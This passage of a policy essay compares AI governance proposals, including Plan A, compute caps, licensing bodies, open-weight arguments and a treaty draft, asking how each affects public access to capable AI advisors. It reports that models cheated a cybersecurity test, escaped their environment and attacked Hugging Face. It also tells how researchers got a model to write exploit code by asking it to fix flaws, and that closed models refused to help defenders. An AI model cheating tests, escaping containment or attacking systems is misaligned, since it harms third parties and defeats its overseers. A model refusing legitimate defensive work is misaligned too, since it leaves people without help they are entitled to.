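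Nobody owns the AI capability above the baseline. The law would allow the strongest AI researcher to be used only in a supervised place, but would not reserve it for anyone. Members of the public could buy computing time in an R&D data centre and have the same access to frontier development as a company's own researchers. They could run experiments on half-trained models or ask an AI to carry out an analysis. They would need money and expertise, and the public database would record their requests.

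It may also be hard to make a model bad at AI research and good at everything else. Much of AI research is programming, statistics and careful experiment. If developers had to weaken a public model in all three, it would also be worse at ordinary software work and much of science.

Plan A would also ban new advanced open-weight models, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* Existing ones would presumably stay in circulation, but people would have to use newer models on somebody else's monitored computers. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reproduces the authors' two main reasons. The first is that a covert project could use a published model to speed up its own research, and the authors' default forecast is that superintelligence would follow expert-level AI by only about two months if companies were free to race. The second is that users can strip the safeguards from a model they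 hold, which matters most for biological weapons. However, the author who replied to the critical post said Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban, so the ban seems to be a precaution that the authors could give up in negotiation.

The baseline would be even lower for private conversations. Under the transparency plan, only models behind the frontier could run without the company keeping a record. According to the critical post, this unrecorded use would also be limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with a much larger allowance for services that sometimes keep records. At the rates assumed earlier for a model with 500 billion active parameters, 100,000 chips would support about 400,000 conversations at once. Smaller models would allow many more, but a person who wanted a confidential adviser would often have to accept a worse one.

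Plan A does address the risk that an advisor's operator secretly shapes its answers. If every step of training left a record, outsiders could look for loyalties that a company had trained into its model. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the Kokotajlo interview, also lists the spread of comparable capability across companies and countries among the plan's principles, so users who distrusted one country's models could turn to another's. Ordinary users would have less protection in an emergency. The transparency plan itself says that companies and governments hold the hard power in a crisis, whatever rules a model normally follows.

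### Slowing the companies of one country

Plan A begins with a treaty, which may never come. It is accompanied by a list of smaller measures to adopt sooner, one of which would limit the gap between the models companies use internally and those they offer to everyone else. Even the critical post supports that idea.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss national measures at more length in *How to pace the US frontier*. It came out in August 2026, just after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. They set out four options, which they call tentative, after less than a week's work. They think the United States could impose some of them at once, though preparation would make the slowdown more effective and reduce its downsides. They argue that China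 would also slow down somewhat, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

Under a temporary pause, the government would forbid companies to improve their frontier models, including unreleased ones. It could enforce this simply by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The public could keep using existing models, probably at lower prices, since the companies would have so much capacity to sell. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap.

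**Minimum shares of compute.** Companies could resume training, but would have to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including secret research on better models. A company could call almost anything safety research, so it would have to publish the code and results from the 25%, with few exceptions. It could still use that compute to improve its models, but its rivals would get the improvements too. The government would adjust the shares based on how fast capabilities were rising, perhaps measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

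The 70% figure is the closest the national proposals come to guaranteeing access. It guarantees an amount of service but doesn't specify who gets it or how good the model has to be. A company could use the whole 70% for banks and software firms, or serve customers an old model while it tested a new one. Even so, keeping that much capacity out of research should push prices down for everyone.

**An age limit for models used in AI research.** Lifland and colleagues propose that companies wait some months after a model's training ends before using it for AI research, and they suggest nine months. Companies could still train and sell the model.

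Suppose a company finished training Model 1 on 1 June 2026 and has since released it. The company finishes training Model 2 on 1 March 2027, tests it for three months and releases it on 1 June 2027.

| From | Best model the public can use | Best model the company may use for AI research | Best model the company may use for other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Model 1 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
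| 1 June 2027 | Model 2 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| 1 December 2027 | Model 2 | Model 2 | Model 2 |

From June to December, a student could use a better model for her homework than the company would be allowed to use to design its next one, which reverses the usual private lead in AI research. In everything else the company would keep its three-month lead, so it could use Model 2 to trade shares or plan a lobbying campaign from March. Even if it never released Model 2, the rule would let its researchers use it from December.

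The rule slows progress by interrupting the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose Model 2 could do almost all the research for a successor and produce it in three months. Without the rule, that pace would give four new generations in a year. Under the rule, Model 2 could not start until 1 December 2027, and its successor would be finished on 1 March 2028. The successor could not start work on the next model until 1 December 2028, so there would be one generation a year. The real slowdown would be smaller, because human researchers and older models would keep working during the wait. The delay would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims.

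Unless the rule also covered outsiders, a university or small start-up could use Model 2 for AI research from June 2027, and an AI company might find it convenient to fund them. Plan A closes this gap by keeping public models bad at AI research. Under either approach, auditors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming.

**A maximum risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a limit. Lifland and colleagues give the example of an existential risk of less than 1% a month. Companies would then have a reason to adopt methods that were safer but perhaps ten times less efficient, and a company with a strong safety case could go faster. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system in principle, but also the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government, because the estimates depend so heavily on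 judgement.

The example shows how hard it would be to choose the number. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year for one company, and to about 38% for four such companies with independent risks. Lifland and colleagues probably meant to illustrate the form of the rule, but people who saw those totals might want a much lower limit. It is hard to see how assessors could tell a risk of 0.1% a month from one of 0.01%.

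They would adopt these measures roughly in order, using either the minimum shares or the age limit but not both, and move to an international system as early as possible.

### Capping the share of compute spent on better models

In November, Larsen and Dean, who also co-wrote Plan A, published a simpler proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would then shift compute away from research that makes models more capable.

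In their illustration, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. After the change, it uses 19% for capability research and 51% for customers, with more for safety research and systems that detect misuse. Customers get about 2.7 times as much compute if the company's total stays the same.

Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models more capable as capability research, even when it also improves safety. That includes algorithm experiments, data preparation, training and the internal use of models for any of these. It also seems to include customer conversations that the company later uses for training. They admit that the boundary is hard to define. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by requiring companies to publish their safety work, whereas Larsen and Dean would have AI systems and people sort jobs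 into categories. Their approach lets companies keep their research secret, but it relies more on classifying jobs correctly.

They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up of AI research by AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough, and it assumes that companies or governments would act within about six weeks of the proposal's publication on 18 November 2026. They published the proposal quickly and have little confidence in its details. They also think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the year to arrange Plan A or a halt.

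Under a cap on the share of compute used for capability, unlike a fixed limit such as MAGIC's, a company can increase its capability compute by buying more chips. In the illustration, capability research and training on customer data together take about 66% of the company's compute. Cutting that to 15% reduces the compute for capability by a factor of 4.4. But if the company doubled its total compute every year, it would be back to the original amount in a little over two years while obeying the cap throughout. Regulators would have to lower the percentage as companies bought more chips, or accept that the cap only buys time, which is all Larsen and Dean ask of it.

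The proposal does not limit a company's release or use of a model it has trained, or require the company to give customers its best model. A company with more compute for customers and less for research would have commercial reasons to offer them a good model, but it could still keep its newest one to itself for as long as it liked.

### What the companies' own leaders propose

The heads of the leading laboratories have also called for common rules. Most of their proposals resemble licensing, in which a developer must get approval before taking a particular step, and the important question is which step that should be.

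Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his version in the summer of 2026. According to TechCentral, he proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the US securities industry funds and which polices brokers under government oversight. A board with an independent majority would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for deceptive behaviour. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The rules would cover foreign and open-weight models but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

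This is a limit on release. If a company submits a model on 1 March, the public might get it on 31 March. If the model fails, the public may never get it. Either way, nothing in the reported proposal prevents the company from using the model itself from 1 March. Someone worried about models that could help terrorists would approve of the limit, since customers could not buy a model that failed. But a failed test makes matters worse for someone worried about the company, because the most dangerous models would be available only to their makers.

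TechCentral reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a June essay for a more powerful government agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal authority to block unsafe models. The FAA approves aircraft designs before airlines carry passengers in them, and it also regulates prototype test flights. An exact copy for AI would therefore cover models that a company uses only internally, though the reported proposal goes no further than the power to block. TechCentral mentions no right of access in either plan, and says developing countries would have access "granted, not guaranteed" by a gatekeeper in Washington.

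In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard by asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and in one case it produced code to exploit them. Anthropic argued that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to switch both models off worldwide overnight, and users waited two weeks to get them back. A published test and a set procedure might have prevented this, but users would still have had no claim to the service, and the government would have kept its export-control powers.

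OpenAI's most recent proposals concern development. A News reports that on 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay asking developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how monitoring would need to improve before they crossed each threshold. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, built on this in a joint post proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before building a more powerful system, and the limits could move as safeguards improved.

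The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and one of the measures would be *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the actual next fragments probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

Suppose a model gave one fragment a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8. Its perplexity over the two would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

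Perplexity is useful for a limit on development because a developer can measure it during training, long before anyone could realistically test whether the model can hack a bank. But developers now also train models by rewarding them for solving problems, which can add a great deal of ability without improving their prediction of ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other tests. Companies would also have to agree on a text that no model had trained on, and on a common way of dividing it up.

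To support its case, OpenAI said it had been put at a competitive disadvantage when it stopped training and testing its strongest models in September while it worked on safety and security. Common limits would let every company be careful without that disadvantage. This is the same "safety tax" argument made for MAGIC, except that MAGIC would be a monopoly. For now, OpenAI is inviting rivals to adopt the limits, and no law requires them to.

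| Proposal | What it would limit | What would loosen the limit | Access for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Development; release of open-weight models and of models good at AI research | Agreement between governments, chiefly the US and China | Required, but with weaker models for AI research |
| Temporary pause (Lifland and colleagues) | Development | A longer-term rule to replace it | More of the existing models |
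| Minimum shares of compute (Lifland and colleagues) | Development | Measured capability rising too slowly | At least 70% of compute for customers, whoever they are |
| Nine-month rule (Lifland and colleagues) | Use in AI research | The passing of nine months | No guarantee |
| Maximum risk (Lifland and colleagues) | Any activity that takes a company over the limit | A stronger safety case | No guarantee |
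| 15% cap (Larsen and Dean) | Development | A longer-term agreement to replace it | More compute for customers |
| Standards body (Hassabis) | Release | Passing the tests | No guarantee reported |
| Federal agency (Amodei) | Models the agency judges unsafe | The agency's approval | No guarantee reported |
| Thresholds (Pachocki, then OpenAI) | Development | Better monitoring and safeguards | No guarantee reported |

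A News reports that the limits in OpenAI's post could also change as human capabilities grow, which could connect them with public access. If "human capabilities" means what people can do unaided, this will hardly ever matter, since people improve slowly. If it includes what they can do with the help of AI, then giving everyone a good advisor would raise human capability, and with it the limit on what companies may build.

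## Access for everyone and no limit above it

Some writers and developers oppose any limit on AI because whoever sets it also decides when to raise it and who may go past it. They would let people build AI systems as capable as they can make them, and many would encourage them to publish the results. They expect wide access to stop any one company or government from dominating the rest. Most of them made their case against licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, so they say little about guaranteeing everyone an advisor. Under their approach, the public baseline would be whatever people could download or buy.

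### Insiders and everyone else

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that safety rules can create a dangerous inequality. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed standards and possibly licences for frontier models. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can make incapable of harm. A government that insists on a guarantee of safety must therefore keep the model from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service. The developer's staff can still retrain the full model, study its parameters and use it to build the next one.

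A licensing board would then decide who may join these insiders, and Howard thinks it might become the most powerful group in the world. He also expects people who want power to steal a model, train their own, or seek jobs in the companies and government departments that control one. The last of these is a serious problem for an exempt project such as MAGIC, because compartments and prison sentences might stop a thief but would not stop an ambitious person whom the members lawfully appoint as director.

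Howard would instead publish powerful models, because he believes most people would use them to create and protect. He compares this to open-source software, which runs much of the internet. The comparison is weaker for training models than for using them. A volunteer can improve Linux on a laptop, while Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. He thought many companies and most governments could pay that, but the middle-power blueprint described earlier exists because even rich countries lack the computers to keep up.

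Publishing a model doesn't give everyone access to it either. *Open for Business* (2023), a study of the politics of "open" AI, found that even the most open systems do not by themselves ensure democratic access or meaningful competition. GLM-5.2, a current open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of ten H100 chips, so a tenant would have to use the model through a hosting company.

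She could choose among hosts, though, and a hospital or a city could run its own copy. This would largely solve the problem of the oracle's operator, since there would no longer be just one.

### Access that nobody can withdraw

After the export controls on Claude Fable 5, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" against any company that proved inconvenient, TechCentral reports. No authority could switch off a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

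Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, thinks this kind of access also makes people safer. In an internal memo that Bloomberg reported in July 2026, he wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and that security comes from participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers (The Next Web, *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*). The usual argument is that many independent people find flaws faster than a small team does. The Next Web also reports that after Washington restricted a frontier model, 100 cybersecurity experts argued in an open letter that the restriction would mainly hurt defenders because attackers would probably get capable models anyway.

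Tang has a commercial interest in openness, because Zhipu's models spread because they are free. The main objection to his view is that mistakes are permanent too. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model can't withdraw it or force anyone to install a fix.

Permanent access to one model also doesn't guarantee access to later ones. If a developer publishes one model and never another, the public keeps that one while private systems improve. In July, Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models. Such limits could not take away GLM-5.2, but they could stop foreigners from getting its successors.

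The attack on Hugging Face that month gave supporters of openness their best recent example. OpenAI models cheated in a cybersecurity test, escaped the test environment and attacked the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports that Hugging Face's security team asked several leading closed models to help analyse the attack, and they refused. The team used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. The industry experts quoted in the article concluded that open models are a reliable fallback. That is fair, but developers of closed models could also solve this problem by giving verified defenders a version that answers such requests.

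Zhipu chose something close to that a few weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company had trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Tang did not retract his memo, but his company evidently thought at least one capability needed a barrier.

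### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most careful alternative to a cap. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI, like electricity, will change society over decades because organisations adapt slowly. They recommend building resilience, a society's ability to limit harm from shocks and recover from them.

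They first argue that safety is hard to build into a model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. A developer can make the model refuse both, which denies help to honest users, or refuse neither. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training are better defences because they work where the fraud would happen.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence comes from computer security. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and defenders gained more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers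 had the upper hand for a time on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They think AI could upset the balance again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

Biology is a harder case for opponents of a limit, because equal access gives defenders little help there. They answer that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments should screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. These measures would still restrict people, though far fewer than a cap on AI would. Their answer is less convincing if a patient enough AI advisor can teach the practical skill.

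They argue against restriction because it depends on a single barrier. They believe a determined country can match frontier capabilities within months and that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. (Judging by Belfield's figures, the handful of firms that make advanced chips may be such a bottleneck.) If governments put all their effort into the barrier and somebody then finds a much cheaper way to train models, the harm comes at once, with nobody prepared for it.

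Narayanan and Kapoor also warn about monoculture. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one widely used AI model could similarly expose every service built on it. A public advisor would carry the same risk if it were the only good one. A government guaranteeing access would do better to fund several systems from different developers, or at least to let people use their guaranteed access on any approved system.

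They do not claim that openness is right in every future. They divide resilience measures into those that help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, and those that might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They put open models in the second group, which they would pursue cautiously, ready to change course. But if the warning came from a model that people had already downloaded, it would be too late to change course.

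### The people who run the limit

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Any cap would do the first two, but a treaty approved by legislatures would avoid the third. They concede that such measures can be justified but expect each one to require another. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to control open models, then commercial access to closed ones, then perhaps the movement of researchers. They foresee a permanent expansion of state power over what people may build and publish, because AI will not be the last dangerous digital technology.

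The best precedent for opponents of a limit is encryption. The US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed that officials should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking. But encryption is mostly a defensive tool, and its code can be short enough that protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of RSA, a standard encryption algorithm. A frontier model is far too large for that. The episode is therefore better evidence that governments overreach than that limits on AI would be impossible or unnecessary.

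Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has two further objections. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expects any government to exempt its own military, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He also thinks regulators write rules for the technology of the moment. California's failed bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a leading model trained for about $6 million. (That figure excludes much of what DeepSeek spent on research and hardware, but the threshold would have missed the model all the same.)

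### How much regulation they would accept

The people who make these arguments disagree about the law. Howard would regulate the use of AI instead of its development. He would hold people liable for the harm they do and require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that training a model can't be harmful, because a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face attack makes this distinction much harder to defend, because OpenAI's models attacked another company while OpenAI was testing them and had not put them into any product. Howard could count a test as a use, but his rule would then have to apply inside laboratories, as a cap on development does.

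Kapoor and Narayanan accept transparency rules and audits. They regard American controls on chip exports as a modest measure and think testing before release could give defenders useful time. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but calls the instinct to centralise access one of the least examined assumptions in the debate. He rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with the companies.

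Buterin comes closest to proposing a limit. His "d/acc" (decentralised, defensive acceleration) means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones without giving central authorities more power. His examples include cheap air testers that detect a new virus and vaccine recipes that any modern medical facility could follow. He criticises people who want to spread AI without improving defences. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who seizes permanent control.

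He would begin with liability, possibly extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. This would give owners a strong reason to secure their computers, but it would also make badly defended hospitals, which Kapoor and Narayanan worry about, pay for being attacked.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from each of three international bodies. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured army or company. However, any one of the bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin regards the pause as temporary because he expects a laptop to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

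### Spreading the shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership instead of capability. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The companies would work under safety rules set by the host country, probably the United States, which would promise not to nationalise them. Foreign rivals would then have a stake in the leading company's success and less reason to race it. Bostrom calls the plan ["basically the status quo"](Bostrom) and is not strongly convinced of it.

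In one version of the plan, several companies compete, which limits what any one of them can do, including the good it can do. Bostrom notes that if one company declines to sell a harmful product, another may sell it. In the single-company version, governments could help the company by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips, which would amount to a cap on everyone else. In either version, the host government could block unsafe products or halt development.

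Bostrom defends the fairness of his plan with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. If the United States nationalised the technology and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 96% of humanity would have nothing. Shareholding is more equal by this measure, but both distributions are extremely unequal, and shareholders get profits and votes rather than an AI system to consult.

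The votes might be less widely spread than the profits. Bostrom illustrates his plan with share classes carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the 1,000-vote shares made up only 1% of the total and the rest carried one vote each, that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. He would prefer both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but his plan does not require it. The plan also does not reduce the private margin, since the company could keep its best model to itself however many people owned shares.

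### What would have to be true

Without a cap, wide access would disperse power only if rivals caught up quickly and developers kept publishing. Kapoor and Narayanan say the best publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, a claim that can be checked against release dates and test scores. But companies have less reason to share once they have caught up. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2026), describes openness as part of China's strategy for catching up, with "everyone building on top of each other".

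Defenders would have to keep pace with attackers, in hospitals and small government offices as well as in software companies. This can be measured by comparing how long each organisation takes to repair a flaw, once a widely available model can find it, with how long attackers take to exploit it. In *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026), one security researcher says he uses frontier models to see which attacks are coming, and worries that restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to do so. His experience supports giving defenders access, but it doesn't show that they will act on the warning in time.

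Finally, a lead must not compound. Howard argues that better AI helps to build better AI, and that big companies get bigger as a result. He uses this as an argument against licensing, but it is just as much a problem in a world without limits, where the leading company may keep its best model private. Suppose everyone else stayed six months behind the leader. If capability doubled every year, the leader would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals. If AI sped up research until capability doubled every two months, the same six-month lead would make the leader eight times as capable.

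## A limit with no exempt project

A compounding lead in AI is dangerous in anybody's hands, even those of an international project with a charter and voting rules, so some supporters of a cap want it to bind everyone. They usually worry most about losing control of the AI itself, and it matters little to them whether a superintelligent system escapes from a company's data centre or a treaty organisation's.

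Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most complete legal text for this position, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They define artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to halt development, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

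### How the draft would limit training

| What a developer wants to do | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Train a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing, and only listed techniques are allowed |
| Train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with some carve-outs |
| Put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing model | Banned |

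The last row covers post-training, meaning any training after a model's main run. The draft counts all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training.

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, the figure MAGIC's designers suggested. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, took about three times that much compute to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability than compute, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will do before training it, so they chose a low number to leave room for error. One of their precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below what its parties already had and made them scrap dozens of large warships.

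Since better methods would let developers get more from each FLOP, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips.

A coalition of member states would run the agreement. Its technical body would test models trained in the monitored range and propose new thresholds if the same amount of compute began to produce more capable models. The United States and China, the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, could each veto a change to the thresholds. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Countries outside the council could make recommendations but not vote.

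No institution would have a standing exemption, but the technical body could permit particular activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some of these permits could cover runs above 10^24 FLOP. These exemptions are less worrying than MAGIC's because each is tied to a purpose, so nobody gains a lasting lead in general capability. Someone must still judge which purposes are safe, and a model trained to design vaccines needs detailed information about viruses that could also be misused.

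### What the public would keep

People would keep the models they already use. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of these models, so governments could not realistically stop people running them. Companies could also go on serving customers from monitored data centres. Monitoring would apply only to clusters larger than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. The parameters of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, fill about ten H100s, so a hospital or a city could keep running its own copy without permission.

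None of this access would be guaranteed. If the technical body could not verify how a data centre was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off. AI chips last only a few years, and the council could also limit how many new ones the world produced each year. A service with a hundred million users might have to ration answers long before its model went out of date.

The agreement would also preserve whatever lead private models had over public ones on the day it took effect. Suppose the best model open to the public scores 80 on the scale used earlier, and a company has an unreleased model that scores 95. The company could keep using its model, and the draft would not require it to give anyone else access. (Under the article on testing models, governments get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees.) Rivals in an ordinary market might close the gap within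 months, but under the agreement they could not lawfully train a model to match it if reaching 95 took more than 10^24 FLOP. The 15-point lead might then last as long as the halt, unless governments also adopted the rule described earlier, which requires a developer to release a model or stop using it.

A public system could improve a little. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a further run of 10^23 would add only 0.5%. The limit applies to each run, and a developer might try several in a row, but inspectors would have to approve every one above 10^22. Smaller runs need no permission. By the draft's estimate, which assumes a faster number format than the earlier calculations here, 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A legal-aid charity could use a run of that size to train an old model on recent housing cases. It could also connect the model to a database of tenancy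 law, which would not change the parameters.

By design, a tenant in 2040 might have an advisor that knew the current law and had better tools, while its general reasoning stayed close to what it was when governments signed. The technical body would also watch for new prompting methods that made an old model perform much better, and could tighten the limits in response. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would continue with official encouragement, and the public would probably notice progress mostly in its medicines.

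The bargain gets worse the longer governments wait. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that the models then in use were too weak to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so their draft polices training more than use. If a halt began now, models like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would stay in service. If an existing model is dangerous to run, the coalition has to inspect what people do with it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge this would be more invasive and might not be possible.

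### Building up to the line

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre would set the limit much higher and encourage developers to build useful systems below it. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He uses "AGI" more narrowly than MacAskill does, for a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence. He thinks people can probably manage a system as a tool if it lacks any one of the three. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and an oracle may be general and intelligent but passive.

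He proposes two hard caps. The first limits the compute that goes into an AI system's output to 10^27 FLOP, which is 1,000 times the MIRI limit and was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. His count includes the compute behind any larger model that supplied training data, so a company could not avoid the cap by training a small model on a larger one's answers. The second limits the speed of any one system to 10^20 FLOP a second. Both caps would apply to everyone until an international agreement raised them.

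The speed cap partly closes the gap noted earlier, that a training limit doesn't stop a company from running far more copies of its model. But the cap still allows a single system to use about 100,000 H100 chips at full capacity. On the earlier assumptions (10^12 operations for each word fragment, and a tenth of the theoretical speed reached in practice), that is enough for a million cooperating copies, more than the number of analysts in any government department, each writing ten fragments a second.

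Aguirre accepts that caps at this level would probably stop superintelligence but not AGI. For AGI he relies on licences and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves fault. Executives could also face personal liability for gross negligence. A developer could still deploy a system if it satisfied the regulator that the system was controllable.

He also says more than Scher and colleagues do about what the public should get. He wants governments and non-profit organisations to develop AI, and he wants assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of their providers'. These should be "widely available to all" through public, non-profit or certified commercial channels, which is close to a public advisor. Because no company, army or treaty organisation could build above the cap, a public developer that reached it could have a system as good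 as any in the world, and the baseline B would then equal the cap C.

Whether a public developer could reach the cap depends partly on money. At the computing rate assumed earlier for an H100, and an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $2.1 billion and a run of 10^24 costs about $2.1 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot to both figures. A low limit would let a public developer match the companies cheaply, since a large city could pay for the biggest lawful training run, but under the MIRI draft the resulting model might well be worse than those people already had. Aguirre's limit allows a much better advisor, but only a national government or a rich foundation could be sure of matching the companies.

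In a note, Aguirre admits that the kind of system he prefers, one that is very general and capable but that nobody can easily make autonomous, may be hard to build. One solution he considers is an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. Such an oracle could explain a lease clause to a tenant, but it might decline to tell her whether to sign, which is the question she most wants answered.

### The dilemma about exemptions

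The case against exempting anyone applies whether the limit is low or high. If it is low enough that everybody is confident that models just above it are safe, states will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and it will be hard to explain why only one institution may. If it is so high that nobody can be sure what models above it would be like, the exempt project can't be sure either, however tight its security.

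The low-limit half of the argument seems right, and the MIRI draft provides some evidence for it. The draft's limit is so low that it needed exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and a real negotiation would certainly add more.

The other half depends on the danger. If the danger is that criminals might use a model to make a pathogen, who has access matters a great deal, and 200 vetted scientists are safer than the general public. If the danger is loss of control, who builds the model matters less, but the number of builders still matters. If each training run of a certain size carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9% when 50 developers do one run each, and 0.1% when a single project does one run. The same limit can therefore be far too high for a whole industry and much less dangerous for one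 project.

That will not satisfy anyone who takes extinction seriously, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths. The argument also assumes that the project stops after one run, but the project's purpose is to go on to the next one.

The dilemma is less serious for a project that has its own compute limit. Bilge's draft treaty would limit its joint laboratory to roughly GPT-4's training compute, and the public has used GPT-4 since 2023 without losing control of it. That record is only partly reassuring, because newer methods would get more out of the same compute, but the laboratory would at least be working near a level that people know something about. MAGIC has no such limit, so the dilemma applies to it in full.

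### Where research would go

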